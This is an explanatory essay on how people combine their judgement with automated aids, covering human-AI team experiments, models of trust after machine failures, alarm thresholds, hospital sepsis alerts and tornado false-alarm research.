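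The crossover is an average over people of varying ability. An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time could help someone who is right 55 per cent of the time and hinder someone who is right 90 per cent of the time. Later reviews support this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people performed better with AI than without it, and they improved more when the AI was better than they were at the task. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis, found the same pattern. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people gained a great deal from an AI that was stronger than they were and little from one that was weaker.

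### Why a person with a better model often does worse than the model

These reviews also compared people using AI with the AI working alone, and those results were worse. Across the 106 experiments, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but outperformed both by 0.46 when the person was better.

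When a task has two possible answers and the errors are equally serious, a person who sometimes overrides the model can do better than the model alone only if more than half of her overrides are correct. A more accurate model leaves her fewer errors to correct, so her overrides are more likely to do harm.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which both outcomes occurred. The researchers kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks.

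| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If participants and the AI made their errors independently, they would disagree about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews, and the AI would be right about 33 of those. To reach 69 per cent overall, participants must have chosen correctly in about 29 of the disagreements, four fewer than if they had always followed the AI. On the same assumption, participants and the AI would disagree about 36 of every 100 birds, and participants would get 22 of those right by always keeping their own answer. To reach 90 per cent overall, they must have got about 31 right, so when they followed the AI in a disagreement, it was usually right.

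Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People and the AI may also have found different birds difficult, which would have made it easier for each to correct the other.

A simpler task shows more precisely how people fall short. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked about 110 people in three experiments to judge whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid answered first, and the participants knew that it was right 93 per cent of the time. They were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and about 90 per cent with the aid, which is less than they would have scored by copying its answer every time.

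They could have done better still by combining their judgement with the aid's. Psychologists measure how well someone tells two things apart with a statistic called *d′*, calculated as

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The aid's *d′* was 3, and the participants' was about 2. If the two judge independently and each judgement gets the right weight, their combined *d′* is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, which corresponds to about 96 per cent correct. The participants' *d′* was a full point below what this method predicted for them. It was also below what they would have achieved by always deferring to whichever of the two was better. They did at least beat a strategy of tossing a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed.

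Bartlett and McCarley think the most likely explanation is that participants adjusted too little to the aid's answers. When the aid answered "orange", participants needed less evidence from the image before answering "orange" themselves, but they lowered their standard by only about half the ideal amount. A model in which each person deferred to the aid at a fixed rate fitted the data about as well, but only if those rates ranged from never to always with no typical value, which Bartlett and McCarley considered less plausible.

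In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for how strong its evidence was. Participants could have deferred to the aid when the number was high and relied on themselves when it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only "blue" or "orange". Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. People may work better with each other than with machines. A conference abstract, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people paired with an aid combined their judgements much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

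The shortfall also appears in tasks more realistic than classifying dots. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses earlier studies in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. People working with AI were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of these studies.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. When the AI's confidence separated them better, more participants outperformed both the AI and their own unaided judgement. This contrasts with the dot experiments, in which people disregarded the strength of the evidence, and with the 2024 review, which found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. Participants in the dot experiments saw values such as 2.14 and learnt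 only that a higher number meant stronger evidence, so they may not have known how to use them.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is right. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was correct. Only ten of the 74 had any conditions with feedback. In those, humans and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse in the rest. The difference was uncertain, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

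The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, combinations did 0.30 better than the better of the two, although this estimate rests on just 24 results and the true difference could easily be zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that provided it may account for the difference. Feedback alone is evidently not enough. Participants in the dot experiments received it after every trial but received no explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no benefit from feedback without explanations.

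More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and finds that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. However, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers with little human checking. Because the analysis excludes simple predictive models, it is only indirect evidence about an alert like the one in Copenhagen.

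Combinations of people and AI did better in that analysis when each handled different parts of a task, although the association may not be causal. In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. A dispatcher who receives an alert from a model works the same way.

The Copenhagen model found about 83 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers but made roughly 3,700 more false identifications, or about 44 for each extra arrest. The dispatchers judged a larger share of all calls correctly, 99.4 per cent against the model's 97.3. The model was better only if finding one more arrest outweighs making 44 more false identifications. If it doesn't, a dispatcher who generally trusts her own judgement over the model's is relying more on the better judge, which the laboratory participants failed to do.

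## How trust in a machine is learned, lost and repaired

To decide when to rely on an alert system, a dispatcher needs some idea of whether its alerts are more accurate than her own judgment. She starts with an expectation of the system and revises it as alerts turn out to be real or false. A failure usually lowers people's trust more than a success raises it. Emergency work also produces so few outcomes that a dispatcher could use a system for years and still misjudge its accuracy.

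### Trust before the first alert

A dispatcher's initial trust in a system comes partly from her general tendency to trust or distrust machines, which varies with age, personality and cultural background, and partly from what she has heard about the system and her experience with similar ones. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, takes this account from a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir and adds that instructions also affect trust. In one driving study, people who were encouraged to trust an automated car when it was introduced to them were later less attentive than other drivers.

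People who expect a machine to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. A manager who promises dispatchers that an alert is better than they are might therefore lose their trust sooner than one who warns them that four in five alerts will be false.

In 1994, Muir proposed that trust in a machine develops in the same order as trust between people. It would rest first on predictability, meaning that the machine behaves consistently, then on dependability, meaning that the user can count on the machine as a whole, and finally on faith that it will cope with situations the user has never seen. When Muir and Moray tested this, they found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of trust at first and predictability came last, which makes sense because new users have no record to judge the machine by.

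A later replication found neither order. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) and Jieun Lee's thesis report that dependability predicted trust best at every stage. But the analysis covered only nine students, whose ratings of predictability and dependability were sometimes too closely related to separate. The order in which trust develops is still uncertain.

### The pasteurisation experiments

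Much of the early evidence on how experience changes trust comes from a simulated dairy. Operators had to heat milk to between 70 and 85 degrees. Colder milk recirculated, while hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators could set the milk pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), the pump's flow rate and its display could each be accurate, off by a constant amount or off by a randomly varying amount. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. They used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less closely they watched it.

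The replication found weaker effects. Random errors in the display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, but errors in the pump itself made no significant difference. Operators performed worse when the pump ran at a constant 10 per cent above the requested rate than when its rate varied slightly at random, yet they did not trust it significantly less. They may have learnt to correct for the constant error, although nine people are too few to be sure.

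John Lee and Moray used a similar plant in 1992 to track how operators' trust changed from one run to the next. Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. It recovered somewhat even while the fault continued, but did not return to its previous level. Their model calculated an operator's trust from her trust on the previous run, the plant's performance and whether a fault had occurred.

Lee and Moray also found that operators tended to hand over control of the pump when they trusted the automation more than their own ability to do the job, and to take it back when the reverse was true. A trainee dispatcher may therefore follow an alert she barely trusts because she trusts herself even less, while an experienced colleague who trusts the alert just as little may ignore it. This is one reason why Patton and Wickens found a weak correlation between trust and reliance.

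It could also explain why people with the same experience of a machine end up using it in opposite ways. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students use a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an aid searched photographs for people and announced "danger" or "safe". The students had to leave the joystick task to check the photographs themselves. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time when it announced "danger" and 84 per cent when it announced "safe", and every student learnt the result of each trial.

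Students reported a threat without checking the photographs after 29 per cent of alerts in the first 25 trials and 54 per cent in the last 25. But few individuals were near that average. By the end, about 15 students accepted more than nine in ten alerts unchecked, and about as many did so for fewer than one in ten. This split could arise if people compare their trust with their self-confidence, because a small difference in either can then move them from one extreme to the other, but Schuler and Yang did not test this explanation. With experience, the students improved at the joystick task, probably because they spent less time checking, but they did not get better at detecting threats.

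### A formula for learning from success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a *Beta distribution*, a probability curve over values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape, and its average is

expected trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Roughly, *a* is the person's evidence for the system and *b* is the evidence against it. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. Both start above zero because people bring some trust and some doubt to a system they have never used.

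Suppose a dispatcher starts with *a* = 18 and *b* = 2, so her trust is 0.90. For illustration, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 4.

| Event | *a* | *b* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| One failure | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 12 successes | 30 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 24 more successes | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| A second failure | 54 | 10 | 0.84 |

The first failure lowers her trust by 0.15, and she needs 36 successes to restore it. The second failure lowers it by only 0.06, because she now has more experience of the system. But she still needs another 36 successes to get back to 0.90, because *a* must grow nine times as much as *b*. Two failures in a row would require 72 successes.

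A machine must therefore succeed 36 times out of 37, or about 97.3 per cent of the time, to keep her trust at 0.90. If a machine succeeds with probability *r*, and successes and failures have weights *s* and *f*, her trust eventually settles at

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

For a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, this gives a trust level of 0.69. More experience will not raise it to 0.9, because she keeps giving failures more weight. Her trust is too low if it is meant to estimate how often the machine is right. It may be more reasonable if a failure does much more harm than a success does good and her trust also reflects that harm.

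Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model learnt from the other participants' ratings, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. For most participants, failures had more weight than successes.

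Some participants did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call those whose trust fluctuated widely "oscillators" and those whose trust stayed low throughout "disbelievers". Four people reported almost no trust from beginning to end, so good performance apparently did little to persuade them.

### What decides how far trust falls

The formula gives every failure the same weight, whatever the machine got wrong. The order of events also has no effect, so 13 successes and one failure lead to the same trust whether the failure comes first or last.

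In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to imagine that they were checking images for military threats or for content harmful to children. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, it flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point, and made no other errors. Participants then rated their trust out of 5.

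Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military task.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Averaged over both kinds of error, trust was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. When Freel and colleagues excluded the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant. Their published list of significant differences also omits the comparison between early and late severe errors.

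Other research has found that early errors damage trust more. Jieun Lee cites a 2012 study in which early failures reduced both trust and use, and Freel and colleagues cite an experiment with a companion robot in which severe errors hurt trust most at the beginning. These results need not conflict with the finding that late errors do more harm. Someone with little experience has less evidence to weigh against a failure. If the dispatcher's initial trust of 0.90 came from *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 0.2, the same failure would lower it to 0.30 instead of 0.75. But a late error is still fresh in people's minds when a researcher asks them to rate their trust. Freel and colleagues asked only once, at the end, so their results can't show how long the damage from a late error lasts.

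The difficulty of the case also matters. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues reported that errors on tasks people found easy particularly damaged their trust in an aid. One of Freel and colleagues' participants objected to a mistake made "in a scenario where a human would not have made that mistake". A dispatcher who hears a caller describe a patient who is talking, and then sees a cardiac-arrest alert, may reasonably doubt the model on harder calls too. That inference can be wrong, because the calls that are difficult for her may not be the ones on which the model tends to fail.

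A machine that signals its own uncertainty may lose less trust when it errs. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared two equally accurate image classifiers that could ask for human help. One was trained to estimate when its answer was likely to be wrong. Participants classified 50 images with each and rated their trust after every image. They rated the classifier that was better at judging when it might be wrong about 40 per cent higher for trust. The participants came from the laboratory that developed the system, so repeating the test with other people would be useful.

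Distrust caused by one failure can spread to parts of a system that work well. In the dairy, distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to independent equipment. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 160 people supervised four drones that identified targets. Participants who knew that one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time trusted the three perfect drones less than participants with four perfect drones did. Distrust may have spread further than in the dairy because the drones all did the same job, while the parts of the dairy did not. If so, a dispatcher who sees an alert fail on calls through an interpreter might start to doubt the alert on every call, but still trust the software that finds the caller's address.

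### Too few emergencies to learn from

People can't adjust their trust in response to a failure they never learn about. In the same drone experiment, participants who received no information about how the drones had performed did not rate the faulty drone significantly differently from the three perfect ones, although they could check the images themselves.

A dispatcher may be in a similar position. She hands the patient to an ambulance crew, takes another call, and won't know whether the alert was right unless someone tells her. False alarms and misses affect trust differently, and a miss is especially easy to overlook because no alert prompts anyone to check. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the user sees each result immediately, and they leave delayed results to future research.

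A person's choices can also limit what she learns about a machine. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump and takes manual control no longer sees how well the automation would have done, so she has little reason to change her mind. An operator who trusts the pump stops watching it closely and may not notice when it fails.

Even perfect feedback would be of limited use when emergencies are rare. Schuler and Yang's students saw 30 alerts in 100 ten-second trials. At the rate in the Copenhagen trial, a dispatcher would need about a year to see that many. Over the whole trial she would have seen about 40, seven of them real. A standard calculation from those numbers gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 33 per cent for the share of alerts that are real, so she could easily conclude that the alerts were much better or much worse than they were.

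A dispatcher would also find it hard to judge how often the system misses a cardiac arrest. A system that misses a quarter of all arrests still has about a 6 per cent chance of catching ten in a row. If she has seen it catch ten, she has good reason to think it helps, but not to assume that a patient's heart is beating whenever it gives no alert. A forecaster in a town that floods once a decade might not see ten floods in a whole career.

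### Repairing trust

Restoring trust after a failure isn't always desirable. De Visser and colleagues distinguish *repair*, which raises trust that has fallen too low, from *dampening*, which lowers trust that is too high. If an alert has become less accurate, dispatchers should trust it less, and restoring their trust would make things worse.

The simplest way to repair trust is for the machine to perform well again. Jieun Lee reports that in Kraus's (2019) study of automated driving, *The more you know*, trust fell immediately after the car asked the driver to take over, then began rising again as the car drove without errors. Trust also recovered with error-free driving in her own driving-simulator experiment. In both studies, trust recovered more fully than in Lee and Moray's dairy study, where the fault continued.

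Whether trust recovers also depends on the stakes. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, people checking content for children often wrote that an early error had put them off the AI, but that its later correct answers had changed their minds. Those doing the military task stayed wary after a severe early error, even though the AI got the other 13 images right.

Other researchers have tested whether a robot can repair trust by explaining itself, apologizing or making promises. Freel and colleagues cite a study of a social robot in which explanations did little to repair trust after an error with serious consequences. In a simulated evacuation, Robinette and colleagues (2015) found that a robot's apologies and promises could restore trust when people next had to decide whether to follow it, but not immediately after its mistake. The later timing may help because people have the message in mind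 when they choose.

Apologies and other verbal responses seem to restore less trust after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had a robot co-worker make several mistakes and respond with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials worked worst. This is reasonable, since an apology gives no evidence that the next answer will be right, and a broken promise is a reason to doubt the next promise. An explanation could be more useful if it told people which answers to doubt. If dispatchers knew that a model made more errors on calls with heavy dialects, they could give less weight to its alerts on those calls without losing trust in its other alerts.

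A software update that fixes a fault can make past failures a poor guide to future performance, whereas Guo and Yang assume that a machine's reliability never changes. The dispatcher still remembers the earlier failures, and has to learn from new calls whether the update worked.

At the rate of alerts in the Copenhagen trial, which hid about half of them, a dispatcher would need nearly seven years to see the 36 real alerts that restore trust in the example. She would also see about 170 false ones in that time. If she counted each of those as a failure, her trust in the alerts would never return to 0.90, and it shouldn't, because fewer than one in five would be real. But she would not have to count every false alert as a failure if she expected an alert only to be worth a few seconds of extra questions.

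## False alarms and misses in hospital and disaster warnings

Copenhagen's emergency service could have avoided many false alerts to dispatchers by raising the model's probability threshold, but the model would then have missed more cardiac arrests. Every alarm designer faces this trade-off, and those who design life-critical alarms usually accept more false alarms to avoid misses. Whether this saves lives depends on how people respond after many false alarms.

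### How one threshold sets both kinds of error

Suppose a detector gives each of 10,000 patients a score, and 200 of them have the emergency it is designed to detect. Scores in both groups follow a normal curve, and patients with the emergency score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average (*d′* = 2.5). The designer can change only the score at which the alarm sounds.

| Threshold | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
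|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62% |
| High | 138 | 62 | 223 | 38% |
| Low | 168 | 32 | 655 | 20% |
| Very low | 187 | 13 | 1,555 | 11% |

The detector is equally good at telling the two groups apart in every row. Lowering the threshold always catches more emergencies, but each step down adds more false alarms per extra emergency caught, about four at the first step, 14 at the second and 47 at the third. A designer willing to accept 20 needless responses to catch one more emergency should stop at the low threshold, while one willing to accept 100 should go at least as far as the very low one.

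The main argument for a low alarm threshold is that a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) note in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that designers have generally chosen low thresholds. Designers may also be protecting their reputations, since investigators can trace a death to an alarm that failed to sound much more easily than to the false alarms that led a nurse to stop checking.

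The argument depends on people responding to every alarm in the same way, however many earlier alarms were false. In the example, the very low threshold catches 19 more emergencies than the low one. If the extra 900 false alarms made staff ignore just over a tenth of the real alarms they would otherwise have answered, the hospital would treat fewer emergencies than it would with the low threshold.

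### Compliance and reliance

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with an alarm that sounds from reliance, in the narrow sense, on one that stays silent. On his account, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. If an alarm often sounds for nothing but never misses an emergency, a nurse has reason to check before acting on it, but she can safely attend to other patients while it is silent. If it never sounds falsely but misses many emergencies, she should act as soon as it sounds but keep watching her patients when it doesn't.

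Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two apart in this way. They asked 32 students to hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. One group had no alarm, and each of the others had a different one. Students knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error to expect. Each of the two imperfect alarms was right in 48 of the 80 trials.

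| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures announced** | None | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| **False alarms** | None | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| **Students' detection (*d′*)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| **Average response time** | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Students whose alarm was prone to misses behaved as Meyer's account predicts. When it sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm. They also caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. Watching the gauge took attention away from the joystick, and their average tracking error was 182, compared with 98 for students with a perfect alarm and 131 for those with no alarm.

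False alarms hurt performance more than the account predicts. Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, about four times as long as those with the perfect alarm. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet their tracking error before any alarm sounded was 243, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. One explanation they offer is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

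The students may instead have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. This would have been sensible, because the system prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds in. Dixon and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, but note that these students took longer to decide once the alarm sounded, perhaps because they double-checked the gauge. The experiment had only about eight students in each group, too few to settle the matter, and Dixon and colleagues call for more research to test the explanations.

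Wickens and colleagues had earlier tracked the eyes of student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures. One imperfect alarm gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three misses and one false alarm. When an alarm sounded while pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the first alarm took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, while those with the second took four. Pilots with the first alarm detected only 42 per cent of the failures during busy periods, compared with 92 per cent for pilots who had no alarm.

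In quiet periods, every group detected every failure. The false alarms therefore did harm when pilots were busy, as emergency staff often are. But each pilot faced only ten failures, so these percentages are based on few events.

Newer experiments with machine-learning classifiers have compared other kinds of error. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had 130 people correct a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. For one group, the model confused cats with dogs. For the other, it put those labels on squirrels and other animals it had not learnt to classify. In both cases, it marked all its errors as low-confidence. The two groups rated its performance about equally and were equally willing to rely on it. The second group corrected errors faster but corrected fewer of them, and felt they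 better understood how the model worked. The experiment provides little evidence about Meyer's distinction because it did not compare false alarms with misses.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. It kills about 11 million people a year. Antibiotics work better the earlier they start, but the early signs of sepsis resemble those of other illnesses, so many hospitals use models that scan patients' records and alert staff to possible cases.

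Researchers have evaluated three of these models in different ways. Epic, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of one Michigan health system. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied how the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), introduced at Johns Hopkins hospitals, affected patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a third model, COMPOSER, in two San Diego emergency departments.

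| | Epic, first version | TREWS | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert volume** | 18% of 38,455 hospitalisations | 6.7% of 469,419 patient encounters | 235 alerts a month |
| **Flagged patients who had sepsis** | 12% | 25% | Cannot be calculated from the results |
| **Clinician response** | Not studied | Clinicians assessed 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those | Nurses chose to notify a doctor after more than half |
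| **Patient outcome** | Not studied | Mortality 3.3 percentage points lower after prompt confirmation | Mortality 9.5%, compared with 11.4% predicted |

Epic's model produced many alerts and still missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it only 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Wong and colleagues found that the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 hospitalisations it flagged. As in Copenhagen, most of the correct alerts gave staff no new information.

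TREWS flagged 82 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and clinicians recorded a judgement on 73 per cent of its alerts within three hours. They were fairly good at telling real alerts from false ones. They confirmed 71 per cent of the alerts they assessed for patients with sepsis and, by subtraction, about 25 per cent of those for patients without it. When they confirmed a real alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they did not.

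Adams and colleagues compared patients whose TREWS alerts clinicians had confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts they had not. This comparison does not show that TREWS saved lives, because the two groups differed in other ways. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for septic patients who lacked typical symptoms or were more acutely ill overall, and some of those patients may have been more likely to die however clinicians responded. A quick confirmation might also mean that the ward had enough staff that day to treat everyone promptly. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were, but this could remove only recorded differences.

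*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER tries to reduce false alarms by labelling an unfamiliar patient "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. According to Boussina and colleagues, this had cut false alarms by 75 per cent in earlier work. In San Diego, nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each a month and closed only 5.9 per cent of them without giving a response. The pattern of responses stayed the same for five months.

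Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived because of COMPOSER's alerts. They compared mortality over 145 days with a statistical prediction of mortality without the alerts, and found it was 1.9 percentage points lower. Measured mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3 per cent in the 705 days before. The rest of the reduction comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4 per cent. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other, and neither hospital had a comparison group treated without alerts over the same months.

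Antibiotics came sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. For one typical patient, the expected wait was 7.7 hours in that case, compared with 14.5 hours when the nurse suspected no infection. The alerts may have sped up treatment, but nurses would also be quicker to call a doctor for someone who looked ill. The study followed only patients with sepsis, so it cannot show whether false alerts led to needless antibiotics.

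A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems, but *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a 2024 editorial on COMPOSER, notes that few medical models have been tested in one and fewer still have shown a meaningful benefit. Boussina and colleagues mention two small exceptions. In a trial of 142 patients, a different sepsis model reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. In the other, at a single centre, patients whose care included Epic's score spent more days alive and out of hospital. That result has not been reproduced elsewhere, but it suggests that a model with a low predictive value may still be useful.

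### What the newer sepsis results add

Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from a score of 14 out of 100 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could therefore get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

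Those percentages count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also counted individual scores and found that staff would have had to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At five minutes per check, that is roughly two to three hours of work per case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint on the same model, reports a similar gap. About 14.5 per cent of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4 per cent of individual alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager who reads only the per-patient figure may underestimate how many false alerts nurses receive.

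Silencing repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. The model may also look more accurate than it is, because Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert can prompt. They did not measure whether patients did better, although 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025.

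The share of sepsis alerts that are correct varies too widely to give as a single figure. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Texas, cites earlier research in which that share ranged from 5.8 to 54 per cent in emergency departments.

Hospital staff often cite *alarm fatigue*, a decline in people's response to alarms as they are exposed to more of them. People may respond less because they learn that most alarms are false or because they don't have time to check them all. The TREWS records contain some evidence of overload. Clinicians were less likely to assess an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts the day before, and they dismissed more real alerts in the evening and at night. But clinicians who had recently responded to an alert were 22 per cent more likely to assess the next one in time. They may have become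 familiar with the system or been inclined to use it anyway.

People do not always act on alerts, even when they get few of them. Copenhagen dispatchers saw only two or three a month, not many more than the San Diego nurses, and hardly changed what they did. The nurses had to judge quickly whether to involve a doctor, so a false alert wasted little time. Their alert also used vital signs and laboratory results that a nurse might not yet have looked at, whereas the Copenhagen model used only what the dispatcher could already hear.

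### Tornado warnings

Weather services face the same trade-off, but the people who receive their warnings have no training and can seldom check them. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false. Forecasters call this share the *false-alarm ratio*, and it equals one minus the positive predictive value.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after controlling for other differences between tornadoes and places. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

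Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to avoid false alarms. The very low threshold in the earlier example has the same problem, but here the evidence comes from deaths and injuries.

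However, the data do not show whether anyone ignored a warning, so researchers have to ask people how they respond. Tornadoes may also be hard to see coming or to shelter from in places where they are hard to forecast, and a statistical adjustment might not remove all of that difference.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. But people's estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, which would be surprising if they had learnt from experience to distrust the warnings. People also differed widely in what they considered a false alarm. For example, a resident who sees a tornado pass through the next town may think the warning was right.

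Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

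These surveys rely on what people say they did or would do, and people may act less cautiously than they say. The warnings have also changed. Throughout the period Simmons and Sutter studied, the National Weather Service warned whole counties, so many people heard warnings about distant storms. Since 2007 it has warned smaller areas around each storm. False alarms may have led to deaths under the old system and may lead to fewer now, but nobody has shown this directly.

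### When it makes sense to ignore an alarm

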